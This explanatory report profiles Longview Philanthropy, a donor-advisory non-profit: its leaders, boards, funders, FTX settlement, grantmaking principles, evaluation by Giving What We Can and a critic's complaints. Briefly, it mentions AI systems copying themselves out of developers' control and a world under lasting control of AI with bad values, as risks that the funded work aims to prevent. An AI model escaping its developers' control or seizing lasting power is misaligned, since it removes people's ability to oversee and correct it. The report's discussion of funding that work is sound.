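# Longview Philanthropy: its leaders and its AI safety grantmaking

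## What Longview is and who runs it

Longview Philanthropy is a non-profit organisation that advises wealthy people on giving their money away. It focuses on global catastrophic risks, particularly those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Natalie Cargill, a former barrister, founded it in 2018. Longview now has offices in Washington, San Francisco and London, and some staff in New York.

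Longview advises donors free of charge. It teaches them about a problem, introduces them to specialists, recommends grants and checks the recipients. The donors keep control of their money and can turn down any suggestion. At a foundation with its own endowment, such as the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which gives from Andrew Carnegie's fortune, trustees and staff decide where the money goes. Longview also runs discretionary funds, which are pools of donors' money that its own grantmakers spend without asking each donor about each grant. Donors to these funds have to trust the people who run them, so who those people are matters more to them than to donors who decide on each grant themselves.

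The US arm's tax filing, reproduced in Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, says its mission is to "move as much impact-adjusted money as possible" to people working on catastrophic and existential risks. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. "Impact-adjusted" presumably means that a dollar counts for more when it goes to a better project. If so, the total amount Longview moves is a poor measure of its success by its own standard, and a better measure depends on someone's estimate of how good each project was.

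### From 2018 to the present

Longview grew up within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Its early outlook was longtermist, meaning that it saw improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, as a key moral priority. In 2021, EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, a wiki entry on the movement's main online forum, described it as a longtermist grantmaker in London. The entry listed three focus areas, with no separate heading for AI: existential risk reduction, institutions for future generations, and global priorities research, which is academic work on which problems matter most. Longview started its nuclear programme in December 2021. Its core priority is now emerging technology, with AI first in the list of areas, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*,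 a profile by the charity that promotes giving pledges.

In late 2022 Longview was legally a project of Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations. This is based on the wording of a November 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the same field, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. Longview's leaders had already set up their own company, which was incorporated on 26 October 2022 according to its official UK register entry, Companies House's *LONGVIEW INC. LTD*. The company seems to have done very little for its first year or so. The figures in Endole's *Longview INC. Ltd*, a commercial summary of its filings, imply almost no assets at the end of 2023, then 11 employees and £10.72 million in the bank at the end of 2024. The company therefore probably took over the running of the British operation during 2024.

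The count of 11 employees excludes anyone on the American payroll, so it is a poor baseline for measuring growth. The November 2026 team page lists 35 staff, not counting Cargill. Ten work in the AI programme, which started the year with six grantmakers, and four work on nuclear weapons. The rest advise donors or keep the organisation running.

### Who decides what

Longview Philanthropy lists a leadership team of five.

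Simran Dhaliwal, the chief executive, coordinates research, grantmaking and advising, so her role covers the work of the heads of both grant programmes. According to The Org's *Simran Dhaliwal*, she taught mathematics through Teach First from 2012 to 2014, then covered European food retailers and takeaway companies as an equity analyst at Goldman Sachs, and joined Longview in August 2019. Longview Philanthropy's biography of her adds that her two-person team at the bank was recognised in 2018 as London's best sell-side stockpickers (analysts who recommend shares to a bank's clients). She first heard about using evidence to do the most good at a Giving What We Can talk at Oxford.

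Katie Hearsum, the president, oversees operations. She advised on financial risk as an associate vice president at Citibank and, after her Oxford degree, spent seven months leading the supply of basic needs to the 750 residents of Ritsona refugee camp, according to her Longview Philanthropy biography. Alysha Glenn, the chief partnerships officer, leads the organisation's work with donors. She founded a consultancy, AG Philanthropy Group, and has more than 15 years' experience advising major donors and fundraising organisations such as the International Rescue Committee and Human Rights Watch, according to her Longview biography. Ruby Emerson is chief of staff to Dhaliwal. She was a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, where she helped large funders make grants, and she also served in the Colorado House of Representatives, where she passed eight bills into law, according to her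 Longview biography.

Michael Aird directs the AI programme. He was previously an associate director at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, part of the American policy institute RAND. He had joined the centre's predecessor in its first months and helped it grow to more than 100 people. Before that he was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Longview Philanthropy's biography of him also lists him as co-founder of and adviser to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and as a board member of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS's page *Michael Aird* confirms the board seat. These ties presumably help him find and judge projects, but they also place him inside organisations of the kind that apply to AI safety funders. A donor to his programme could reasonably ask how he handles grant applications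 from them.

Carl Robichaud heads the nuclear weapons programme and co-manages its fund, though he is not on the leadership team. He is the only programme head who came to Longview from a large endowed foundation. According to his Longview biography, he led nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade, after research posts at The Century Foundation and the Global Security Institute.

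Four programme officers work under Aird. Zach Freitas-Groff covers digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally), how middle powers could help govern AI, and how to make the future go well once AI has transformed the economy. Ajay Karpur leads on AI security, which means preventing anyone from stealing or sabotaging the most advanced systems and preventing the systems from copying themselves out of their developers' control. Will Hodgkins leads on technical AI governance, including compute verification, which means finding ways to check what other parties are doing with their AI chips. Ben Stewart investigates AI grants and has no listed speciality.

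Below them are four associates. Harrison Gietz is a generalist, Kendrea Beers covers US AI policy, Austin Smith covers digital minds, and Luke Marks covers compute verification. Suryansh Mehta is the programme's chief of staff. Koji Flynn-Do investigates AI grants while working on the advisory side, so talking to donors and picking grants are not strictly separate jobs.

### Changes at the top

Cargill withdrew from running Longview in at least two steps. In mid-2024, Companies House listed her and Dhaliwal as the UK company's only directors, with the occupations "President" and "Ceo". The board that supervised the two senior executives therefore had no other members. Three outside directors joined on 28 November 2024, and Cargill left the board the next day.

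Natalie Cargill kept her title for another year and a half. In June 2026 Longview's website still listed her as "Founder & President", and Longview's biography of her began with her work helping individual philanthropists plan their giving. By early August the team list gave her title as founder only. A later version of the biography omits the sentence about philanthropists and covers only her earlier career, including the bar, work with the United Nations Human Rights Council and a TED talk in April 2023. This suggests that she gave up the work with philanthropists along with the presidency. Hearsum, who was chief operating officer early in 2026, is now president. Longview does not appear to have announced the change or given a reason for it.

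Dhaliwal's promotions are harder to date. The Org lists co-CEO and managing director among the titles she has held since 2019, but gives no years for them.

Two people with senior roles in AI grantmaking are also missing from the November 2026 list. Gavin Weinberg was still managing director in December 2025. He oversaw day-to-day decisions, particularly on strategy and AI grantmaking, and had earlier been interim head of the AI grantmaking team, according to Longview Philanthropy's biography of Gavin Weinberg. Nobody now has his title. Aidan O'Gara led grantmaking on US AI policy and was still on the site in June 2026. Longview Philanthropy's biography of Aidan O'Gara lists earlier research at organisations including the Center for AI Safety and the forecasting group Epoch. Beers, a senior associate, now focuses on US AI policy, but the page lists no officer who leads on it. No leaving date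 or reason is public for either Weinberg or O'Gara, and both departures may be ordinary turnover. Still, anyone who judges the AI programme by its 2024 and 2025 grants is partly judging the work of people who no longer seem to be there.

### The legal entities and their boards

Longview is the trading name of two bodies. One is Longview Philanthropy USA Inc., a US 501(c)(3) public charity, so American donors can deduct their gifts. It has had that status since February 2024 and reported revenue of $10.0 million, according to the tax data in *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*. The other is Longview Inc. Ltd, a not-for-profit UK company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders.

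The relationship between the UK company and the US charity changed during 2026. In April, Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* described them as separate and independent organisations, each solely responsible for its own activities. By late November Longview Philanthropy had rewritten the page, and the UK company is now a subsidiary of the US charity, so the American board has ultimate control. In April that board's members were Ben Millwood, Justin Rockefeller and Tyler Whitmer, none of them on Longview's staff. The UK board then consisted of Dhaliwal, Peter McIntyre, Richard Parr and Jona Glade. Glade left on 14 May, according to CorpSignals' *Longview Inc. Ltd*, leaving three directors. The new version of the page lists no board members, so a donor who wants to know who now sits on the American board will have to ask or wait for the charity's next tax return.

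Longview also has an advisory board, whose members don't have the legal duties of directors. They are Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation; Luke Ding, an investor and philanthropist; and Taryn Jensen of the Giving Pledge, the campaign that asks billionaires to promise to give away most of their wealth. Three donors have signed the Pledge after Longview introduced them to it.

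### Who pays for it

Longview doesn't charge donors for advice, so its salaries need another source of funding. The largest known source is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In 2023 it recommended four grants for Longview's operating costs, totaling about $4.02 million, according to *Longview Philanthropy*, a page published by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Good Ventures also lists a grant of $15,961,273 for operating costs from October 2024. Open Philanthropy separately describes a grant of £900,000, or about $1.14 million, but this is probably one of the four from 2023, so it should not be counted twice.

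Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to Longview, totaling about $22.3 million. Roughly nine-tenths of that is general support. The rest went to specific projects, including $770,076 for AI policy work at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and $500,000 for nuclear security grantmaking.

Longview also has private backers. The EA Forum profile *Longview Philanthropy*, written when Cargill was still president, lists Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert, along with unnamed philanthropists and foundations, but gives no amounts. Rockefeller also sat on the American board in April 2026. Donors often sit on the boards of charities they support, and a director who has given money may well watch the spending more closely.

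Longview's dependence on Open Philanthropy seems the more important point. Because Longview charges no fee, it has no reason to flatter clients to keep their business, but its biggest known backer also makes grants on AI and pandemics. Donors who want advice independent of Open Philanthropy should know that it has been paying for Longview's.

The other large sum in Longview's history came from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking body that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, put it at $15 million, as did the EA Forum's wiki as of July 2022. Neither source separates money for running costs from money for Longview to grant to others, so the full sum was not necessarily operating support. Kahn also reported that Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, was an adviser to Longview, and that William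 MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, advised both organizations. Neither man is on Longview's advisory board today.

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, lawyers for its bankrupt estate tried to recover its donations. A year later they asked a Delaware court to approve a settlement under which the American arm of Effective Ventures would pay more than $22.5 million, as Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. The British arm also settled, and together the two paid $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX in 2022, according to Robinson (2023) in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Mintz, a law firm Effective Ventures hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. Its inquiry covered the leaders of sponsored projects.

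Some of the returned money had been Longview's. In the comments on *Habryka's quick takes*, on the EA Forum, someone who had read the court filing reported that FTX had earmarked the American arm's money mostly for Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism, with about $4 million for three other recipients. That leaves around $18.5 million for the two. Kahn's figures for their awards, $15 million and $13.9 million, total $28.9 million, more than both arms of Effective Ventures received from FTX that year for all purposes. So either FTX failed before paying the awards in full, or some of the money reached the recipients by another route. Longview's exact share is not public. Whatever portion passed through Effective Ventures went back to the estate, and Effective Ventures said at the time that none of its projects would have to find additional money for the settlement.

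## What its leaders say about AI risk and giving

Longview's official position is that AI systems will probably outperform people at nearly all tasks within the coming decades. On its web page *Grantmaking*, which sets out its approach, Longview says this could bring "unprecedented abundance" but also makes AI one of the most unpredictable and potentially catastrophic areas of technology. The page is undated, but it mentions the Frontier AI Fund, a private fund that Longview started in late 2024, so this version dates from then or later.

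Longview doesn't explain there how the catastrophe would come about, and its other official texts stress different routes. Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an older text from Cargill's time as president, covers two. It says developers need to work out how to build systems that reliably pursue their users' goals, which is a worry about losing control. It also says companies and governments need to coordinate so that a "malicious or reckless actor" doesn't decide the world's future. The current home page, Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, mentions only misuse as an AI risk, alongside nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, from 2025 or later, describes Longview's public fund for donors of any size and has a similar emphasis, warning that within a decade AI could strain democracy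 and make biological and cyber attacks easier.

The AI programme still works on keeping systems under their developers' control, so Longview's leaders have probably changed how they present the risks more than what they believe. Misuse is also easier to explain to a new donor.

The older page relies on a 2022 survey of researchers who publish at two leading AI conferences. On average, they gave a 14% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This average shows that some experts are seriously worried, but not what a typical one thinks. It would also be about 14% if one respondent in seven were certain of disaster and the rest gave it no chance.

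### The five grantmaking principles

Longview Philanthropy lists five principles. Radical impartiality means that everyone counts equally, including people not yet born. Longview expects that, if things go well, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the future, so it calls future generations "the focus of our work". Intellectual honesty means sharing assumptions and doubts with donors rather than just telling them what they want to hear. A scientific mindset means using current research and estimating impact in numbers where sensible. Win-win scenarios means that work to protect future people often helps people now.

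The remaining principle, hits-based giving, comes from venture capital. Longview looks for neglected projects that could do enormous good, and says that matching one of the great philanthropic successes of the twentieth century would justify all its efforts. It also describes itself as risk-neutral, meaning it judges projects by their average result rather than by how often they fail.

Suppose a funder has $10 million and every project costs $1 million. A safe project is certain to protect 100 people. A risky project has a 5% chance of protecting 10,000 people and otherwise achieves nothing. On average the risky project protects 500 people (0.05 × 10,000), five times as many as the safe one, so a risk-neutral funder backs ten risky projects. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the funder will probably achieve nothing, but it would make the same choice again.

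A funder with poor judgement would look much the same to donors. If the true chance of success were 0.5%, each risky project would protect only 50 people on average, half as many as the safe one, and ten failures in a row would happen about 95% of the time. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of whether a funder has good judgement, so donors have to judge the reasoning behind the grants as well as the results. This makes it especially important for a hits-based funder to be honest about its assumptions.

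### Natalie Cargill

Cargill's early case for giving was about future generations. In their essay collection *The Long View*, Cargill and John (2021) argue that today's philanthropists have the power and the duty to protect all future people. Tyler John was Longview's head of research when he and Cargill edited the collection.

Her own chapter is about the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take seriously for their own sake. Her main example is John Howard, an eighteenth-century sheriff who inspected hundreds of prisons, spent £30,000 of his own money (about £3.5 million today) and persuaded Parliament to pass two reform acts. Cargill argues that small groups of donors and activists have widened the circle before, and should now widen it to include future people. She wants legal representation for them and more research on how to improve the long-run future.

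Cargill also defends risky bets in the chapter. She writes that nobody knows how many reformers failed before Howard, but that his one success would have been worth the time of millions. Howard was chosen as an example because he succeeded, though, so his story can't show how often such bets succeed. Cargill hardly discusses AI. Amanda Askell, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the collection's chapter on that subject.

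Two years later, Cargill's TED talk in Vancouver on 19 April 2023 was mostly about people alive today. She asked what would happen if the richest 1% of people gave away 10% of their income or 2.5% of their wealth, whichever was higher. The accompanying factsheet, Longview Philanthropy's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems* (2023), estimates the extra money at $3.5 trillion or more in the first year. Most of it would go to problems such as extreme poverty, unsafe water and hunger. AI safety would get $1 billion and nuclear risk $2 billion, together less than a tenth of one percent of the total. These sums are small because both fields were small. Longview estimated that research on making advanced AI safe received less than $100 million a year, so $1 billion would increase it tenfold.

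*Breathing deep and embracing humanity's full potential* (2023), TED's notes on the talk, says that 10% of the top earners' income would be enough. Longview's figures don't support that. A tenth of those earners' income is $1.8 trillion to $2.4 trillion, and the rest of the $3.5 trillion depends on people giving away part of their wealth.

The factsheet's AI argument is mainly about loss of control. Even the people who make these systems don't understand them well, and a system more powerful than humans could harm them without malice, as engineers flood an anthill when they build a dam. Its proposed remedy is to make AI "safely, robustly, and provably aligned with human goals". According to a machine-made summary of the talk, Video Highlight's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems*, Cargill also called for pressure on AI companies to slow down and, when necessary, stop. The factsheet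 doesn't include that demand, so confirming it would require her exact words.

Cargill and four co-authors later expanded the factsheet into a report. Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues, in *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, link to sources from July 2023, so the report came out then or later. They compare humanity's possible future with that of chimpanzees, which are stronger than people but have little say over what happens to them. They also give a more specific shopping list for AI:

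- tests for dangerous capabilities
- interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained system
- research on governance
- training for new researchers
- forecasts of AI progress

The report raised the AI sum to $1.5 billion and the nuclear sum to $6 billion. The nuclear sum tripled because the original calculation assumed that an endowment would earn 7.5% a year, while the new one assumed 3% after inflation. Six of the talk's eleven figures changed by 15% or more, although Moorhouse and colleagues describe their changes as small, usually a few percentage points. The AI and nuclear sums are best treated as rough indications of scale.

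Cargill went over the same sums with TED's head, Chris Anderson, in The TED Interview's *How to solve the world's biggest problems* (2024). She was also due to speak on 7 May that year about which of the past decade's AI warnings had held up, according to IAI's announcement, *AI Risk*. She no longer runs Longview, so her talks are better evidence of how it formed its views than of what its current leaders think.

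### Simran Dhaliwal and Michael Aird

Dhaliwal appears to have published little on AI under her own name. Giving What We Can filmed her main public interview at an effective altruism conference in London. It came out on 10 August 2022, when she was co-chief executive. The interview covers Longview and her route into effective giving, including how she would present longtermism to a new audience, how Longview helps donors choose between causes, and what small donors can do better than large ones. None of the chapter headings mentions AI.

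In 2022, Giving What We Can noted that all of Longview's senior staff had signed its pledge to give away at least 10% of their income. Longview now says on its *About* page that "many" have. It has grown a lot since 2022, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has dropped the pledge.

Aird discussed AI strategy in more depth before he joined Longview, while he was at Rethink Priorities. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, he talked about how to decide what to do about the risk. Chartable's description of the episode lists threat models (accounts of how AI could cause a disaster) and "theories of victory" (accounts of how the world could avoid one) among the tools he covered.

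A funder's theory of victory affects which grants look worthwhile. If a funder thinks the world's best chance is for a few careful developers to stay ahead until they have made AI safe, protecting those developers from theft is a high priority. A funder who hopes for an international limit on AI training would care more about ways to check how other countries are using their chips. Longview has staff working on both problems but doesn't name a preferred theory on its grantmaking page. A prospective donor could ask Aird which theory he thinks most likely and which grants he would drop if it proved wrong.

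### Nuclear weapons and AI

Matthew Gentzel investigates grants for Robichaud's nuclear programme. The public case for the programme is about war and is strong even without AI. Longview Philanthropy says that the risk of nuclear use has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people immediately and threaten billions more through failed harvests. Longview's nuclear grants therefore focus on possible wars involving the United States, Russia and China.

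AI comes up mostly as something that could make a crisis harder to manage. In a footnote to the 2023 factsheet, Longview Philanthropy lists AI use in surveillance, planning and advising among the technologies with uncertain effects on nuclear stability. Moorhouse and colleagues, who thank Robichaud among many others for his help, repeat the point and add that better remote sensing and cyber weapons could make a first strike more attractive. A country that can find its rival's hidden missiles has more reason to attack them, which gives the rival more reason to launch early.

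They also recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 decided that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If armed forces rely on AI for warnings or advice, people in his position will have to decide how far to trust it. The report recommends money for groups that reduce false alarms and prepare officials for such decisions. Neither Robichaud nor Gentzel is an author of these texts, so the texts are evidence of Longview's thinking and not of either man's views on AI.

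### Future generations or people alive now

Longview has used two arguments for much the same work. Cargill's 2021 chapter starts from the interests of future generations, while her TED talk and the nuclear programme mostly appeal to the interests of people alive now. In November 2023 Longview renamed its public fund from the Longtermism Fund to the Emerging Challenges Fund. The new name also moved the emphasis towards the present, but Longview's grantmaking principles still put future generations first.

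The main objection to longtermism is that it neglects people who need help today. In an essay listed in Democracy Journal's *Philanthropy*, Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali ask whether looking so far ahead means "giving short shrift to the present". Longview replies with the win-win principle that unsafe AI and nuclear war threaten people alive now, so preventing them helps both present and future people. That is true, but a donor could also help people now by paying for malaria nets, so the reply is sufficient only if work on AI compares well with such alternatives.

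In a chapter of Cargill and John's collection, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley give numbers that help to test this. They start with a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. If £1 billion of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, each £10,000 would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. They estimate that the best charities helping people today save about four lives for the same money.

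Almost all of that advantage comes from the distant future. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and only the eight billion people alive now are counted, each £10,000 saves 0.8 of a life on average, a fifth of what the best ordinary charities achieve. To match those charities, the £1 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points. For someone who accepts the survey's average of 14%, that means reducing it to 13.995%. Nobody can measure a change that small, but it doesn't seem unreasonable to hope for from £1 billion. So people who think the risk is that high can support AI safety just for the sake of people alive now.

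The paper also answers the objection that nobody can predict the effects of an action centuries ahead. It compares history to a golf ball blown around a green by the wind. Most pushes make no lasting difference, but once the ball drops into a hole it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and a world under the lasting control of AI systems with bad values could be another. This reply works for actions that clearly change the odds of a permanent outcome, but it is less helpful for a grant whose effects depend on a long chain of political events.

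The win-win reply also fits some of Longview's work better than the rest. Preventing a nuclear war or an AI-assisted biological attack would benefit people alive now. The case for Freitas-Groff's work, particularly on digital minds, depends much more on concern for beings who don't exist yet. Donors who care mainly about the present generation may therefore prefer to approve grants one by one.

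## How Longview advises donors and chooses grants

Longview decides how much time to spend on donors mostly by how much they plan to give. Its core service is for people who give more than $1 million a year and might later give far more. According to a 2025 post by Longview on the EA Forum, these donors get help moving their money and an assessment of what it achieved, in addition to the usual teaching, introductions, recommendations and checks on recipients. Longview often has to teach these donors about AI, pandemics or nuclear policy first.

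The same post announced a lighter service for people who want to give over $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for doing so. They get an introductory call with Dhaliwal or a programme officer, who looks for grants that suit their interests, location and industry. They can then fund the AI team's top recommendations directly or give to the private Frontier AI Fund (FAIF). Longview also offers talks and dinners for groups, and had already held sessions for finance professionals in December 2024 and for employees of a tech company in February 2025. People with less to give can use only the public funds, and the one that covers AI closed to new gifts in 2026.

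Longview Philanthropy now says its advisory team is building a network of major donors, with invitation-only gatherings of philanthropists and experts. Three donors signed the Giving Pledge after Longview introduced them to the campaign. One extra signature could matter more than years of ordinary grant advice, but these donors may have been close to signing anyway.

Longview also finds clients by asking people who know a potential donor for an introduction. It promises to follow their wishes about how to approach the donor.

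### When a new donor's money goes further

Longview argued in the 2025 post that a gift from a new donor can be several times as valuable as the same sum from an existing one. It was referring to projects that the largest funders are unlikely to fund in full, projects that can only take money from certain donors (those in a particular country, for example), and projects that would benefit from a wider mix of backers.

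It gave no calculation, but a simple example shows that the claim depends on how well a large funder would spend the money it saves. Suppose a new donor gives $100,000 to a project that a large funder would have paid for with 90% probability. On average, the gift adds only $10,000 to the project's funding and frees $90,000 for the large funder's next choice. If a dollar does a quarter as much good there, the gift does as much good as $32,500 of extra funding for the original project. The same gift to an equally good project that nobody else would fund is worth the full $100,000, about three times as much. But if the large funder's next choice is 90% as good as the original project, the first gift is worth $91,000 and the gap almost disappears.

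The claim therefore depends on how well the largest funders can use the money they save. Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by its staff, says that many critical gaps still have no good applicants and that Coefficient Giving needs more grantmakers to fill them. Money that Coefficient Giving saves may therefore sit unused for a while, which supports Longview's argument.

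Some recipients accept money only from certain kinds of donors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Someone who made a fortune in property or retail can still fund it.

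### From longlist to recommendation

Longview starts with neglected problems that would matter greatly if solved and on which money can make quick progress. Then it looks for the most promising parts of each. For example, Longview says on its process page that before COVID-19 it was looking for projects that could speed up vaccine production. Its researchers and a network of outside experts supply a longlist of projects, and staff investigate the best of them.

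Giving What We Can (GWWC) examined this process in 2023, when it was deciding whether to recommend the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF). Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, acknowledges the evaluation's limits. GWWC had about ten researcher-days for each organisation it evaluated, and planning and discussion took up much of that time. Its researchers saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, and nearly all of the reasoning behind several ECF grants. They had little specialist knowledge of the field. GWWC also declared a conflict of interest. It had started the fund, asked Longview to run it and written the fund's public reports, and both organisations were then part of Effective Ventures. GWWC stopped writing the reports partway through the evaluation.

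GWWC recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. The other half would go to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many smaller grants, often to individuals. GWWC found no clear reason to think an extra dollar would do more good at one than the other.

Townsend was surprised by the size of Longview's network and how actively Longview used it. Longview had helped shape several projects before funding them, and had been closely involved in creating one new organisation. But the evaluators saw only one project that Longview had examined thoroughly and then did not fund, so they could say a good deal about the quality of the grants Longview made but very little about whether it was turning down better ones.

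Each investigation has two rounds. In the first, staff ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it relies on, how good the key people are, how similar work has turned out and how cost-effective the grant looks. They also ask how it could fail or do harm, and what would happen without Longview's money. In the second, they resolve any remaining questions, set the budget and make concrete predictions about the results.

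What would happen without Longview's money is the hardest question to answer from outside. When several funders like the same project, each can save money by waiting for another to pay, but if they all wait, the project gets too little. Longview calculated its share of one older grant using a method meant to avoid this, but redacted the calculation before showing GWWC the file. Townsend found plenty of indirect evidence that Longview coordinates with other funders, including cases where they agreed on amounts, but did not check detailed examples. Townsend also thought the ECF was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to replace money that someone else would have given. The other funder can then spend its money elsewhere, so the grant isn't necessarily wasted, but this should matter to a donor who wants to fund something that would not otherwise exist.

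Longview recommends a grant only if at least two staff members regard it as exceptional. This rule is less strict when more people vote. Suppose each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a mediocre project exceptional. Two people would both make this mistake 1% of the time, while at least two out of ten would make it about 26% of the time. In early 2025 the AI grantmaking team had two members, O'Gara and Freitas-Groff, and the programme now has ten. If only the investigator and one reviewer assess each grant, the growth makes no difference, but Longview doesn't say on its website who counts towards the two.

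Longview also had no fixed standard for "exceptional" in 2023. It ranked the available grants informally and funded those at the top, but also considered whether to save the money or pass the idea to another funder. Several other evaluators that GWWC studied, including the Long-Term Future Fund, scored grants on a defined scale with a minimum score for funding. Longview replied that a scale would take a lot of work to build and keep up to date, and that it made few enough grants to compare them directly. Townsend accepted this. Longview said it would consider changing its method if it made many more grants. Its AI programme now has five times as many people as in early 2025, so it has probably reached that point.

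### What donors receive and what happens next

Donors get a written report on each recommended grant. According to Longview, the report explains how the grant is expected to have an impact and gives the main premises and evidence, followed by the best case against the grant and the reasons for recommending it anyway. It also includes numerical predictions and a plan for tracking the results.

Townsend followed one ECF grant through this process in some depth. Another funder had referred the project to Longview, which consulted an earlier funder of the work and two independent advisers whom Townsend considered among the best qualified anywhere. Longview also checked references for the people involved and made later payments depend on the first year's performance. The evaluators looked for gaps in the reasoning and found none that mattered, but they had to rely on Longview and its advisers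 for most of the technical premises.

Other files were less thorough. One had very little on how large the grant should be, and another, on an older grant, listed only good points about the people it would fund. Longview's internal papers almost always considered the case against a grant, but the ECF's public reports left it out. GWWC, which wrote those reports, took most of the blame for the omission. For some ECF grants, GWWC saw only what Longview had sent to donors, which generally covered fewer considerations than Longview had weighed internally. Donors who read the report on a grant may therefore see fewer of the doubts than the staff did.

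Longview's process was weakest in 2023 at checking predictions. Forecasts were optional, and Longview told GWWC that it reviewed them only when deciding whether to renew a grant. This is a loss for a hits-based funder, because it could test its judgement long before any big success by forecasting smaller steps, such as whether a group will hire a director or publish a standard within a year. If Longview gives 50 such events a 70% chance each, about 35 should happen. If only 20 do, it is overconfident, and donors can discount its estimates. Townsend used public information to check the forecasts for one older grant and found that the recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected, but one grant is too few to show whether Longview's forecasts are generally accurate.

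Longview now describes predictions as a standard part of its reports. It doesn't mention any routine scoring of them across all grants.

Once a donor approves a grant, Longview examines how the recipient is governed, confirms its legal registration and asks about any big changes ahead. The money may come from the donor's foundation, from a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose owner recommends where the money goes) or from one of Longview's own funds. The recipient confirms receipt in writing and agrees to answer later questions. At regular check-ins, staff ask whether the grant has made the world better, how its results compare with their expectations and whether they would make it again. Longview conducts a new investigation before any renewal.

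GWWC intended to evaluate the fund again, compare it with more alternatives and look at more of Longview's best past grants. The 2023 findings are still useful evidence of how Longview worked at the time, but the AI team has changed almost completely since then, and the fund GWWC evaluated no longer accepts donations.

### The dispute over trust

In mid-2026 Oliver Habryka criticised Longview in a conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects directly. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Chen warns that the AI software used to edit the transcript sometimes distorted what the speakers meant, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

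Habryka's complaint starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A rich person hands money to someone else to spend and can't easily tell whether that person is doing it well. Profits eventually give some indication for a business investment, but there may never be a clear result from a grant to reduce the risk of an AI disaster. Habryka thinks the charity evaluator GiveWell dealt with this well by publishing its reasoning, so that anyone could check it. He says Longview "kind of never even tried" to do that and relies on building close relationships with its donors.

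He expects this to distort the choice of grants, because an adviser who depends on a donor's trust has a reason to suggest projects that sound sensible after a minute's thought and hold back those that sound strange. Habryka says Longview has had to pick grants that look credible and legible, meaning that a non-specialist can follow the case for them, and that this often "gets rid of 99% of the impact". He also calls some of the support for Longview "kind of a con", because he thinks people in effective altruism praise it out of fear that the money would otherwise never reach charity. He still thinks Longview's advice is probably better than what donors would get from others in the same position. Chen said he mostly agreed with Habryka.

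Habryka has a stake in the argument because his organisation now runs Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that competes for the same donors and has completed its first round of grants. He told Chen that evaluators rank the applicants in the order they would fund them, and software then works out which grants an extra $1 million would pay for. The donor sees the result before committing any money, which makes the process easier to inspect than a private recommendation. But donors still have to choose which evaluators to believe, and most will know little about the projects being ranked.

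GWWC's evaluation supports part of Habryka's case. The donor papers left out some of what staff had considered, and Townsend acknowledged that the ECF's preference for legible grants could exclude better ones. But GWWC had wanted that preference when it set up the fund as a default for ordinary donors. It needn't apply to private advice, where Longview has time to explain an unfamiliar idea. The 99% figure is hard to believe as a general estimate. Townsend had once suspected that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller, less legible grants did more good than the ECF's typical grant, but no longer thought so after evaluating both. GWWC couldn't measure the difference precisely, but it would probably have noticed a hundredfold gap. Testing Habryka's claim properly would require a list of the projects Longview rejected or never showed to donors.

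Longview has good reasons to keep some of this private. A reference is more useful if the referee can say that a project's leader is disorganised without the leader reading it. Publishing the case for a grant on biological or computer security could also reveal the weaknesses that the grant is meant to fix. GWWC itself withheld the details of individual grants to protect confidential information. But Longview could still give donors the full case against a grant, and let an outside reviewer check its forecasts in confidence, much as it opened some files in 2023.

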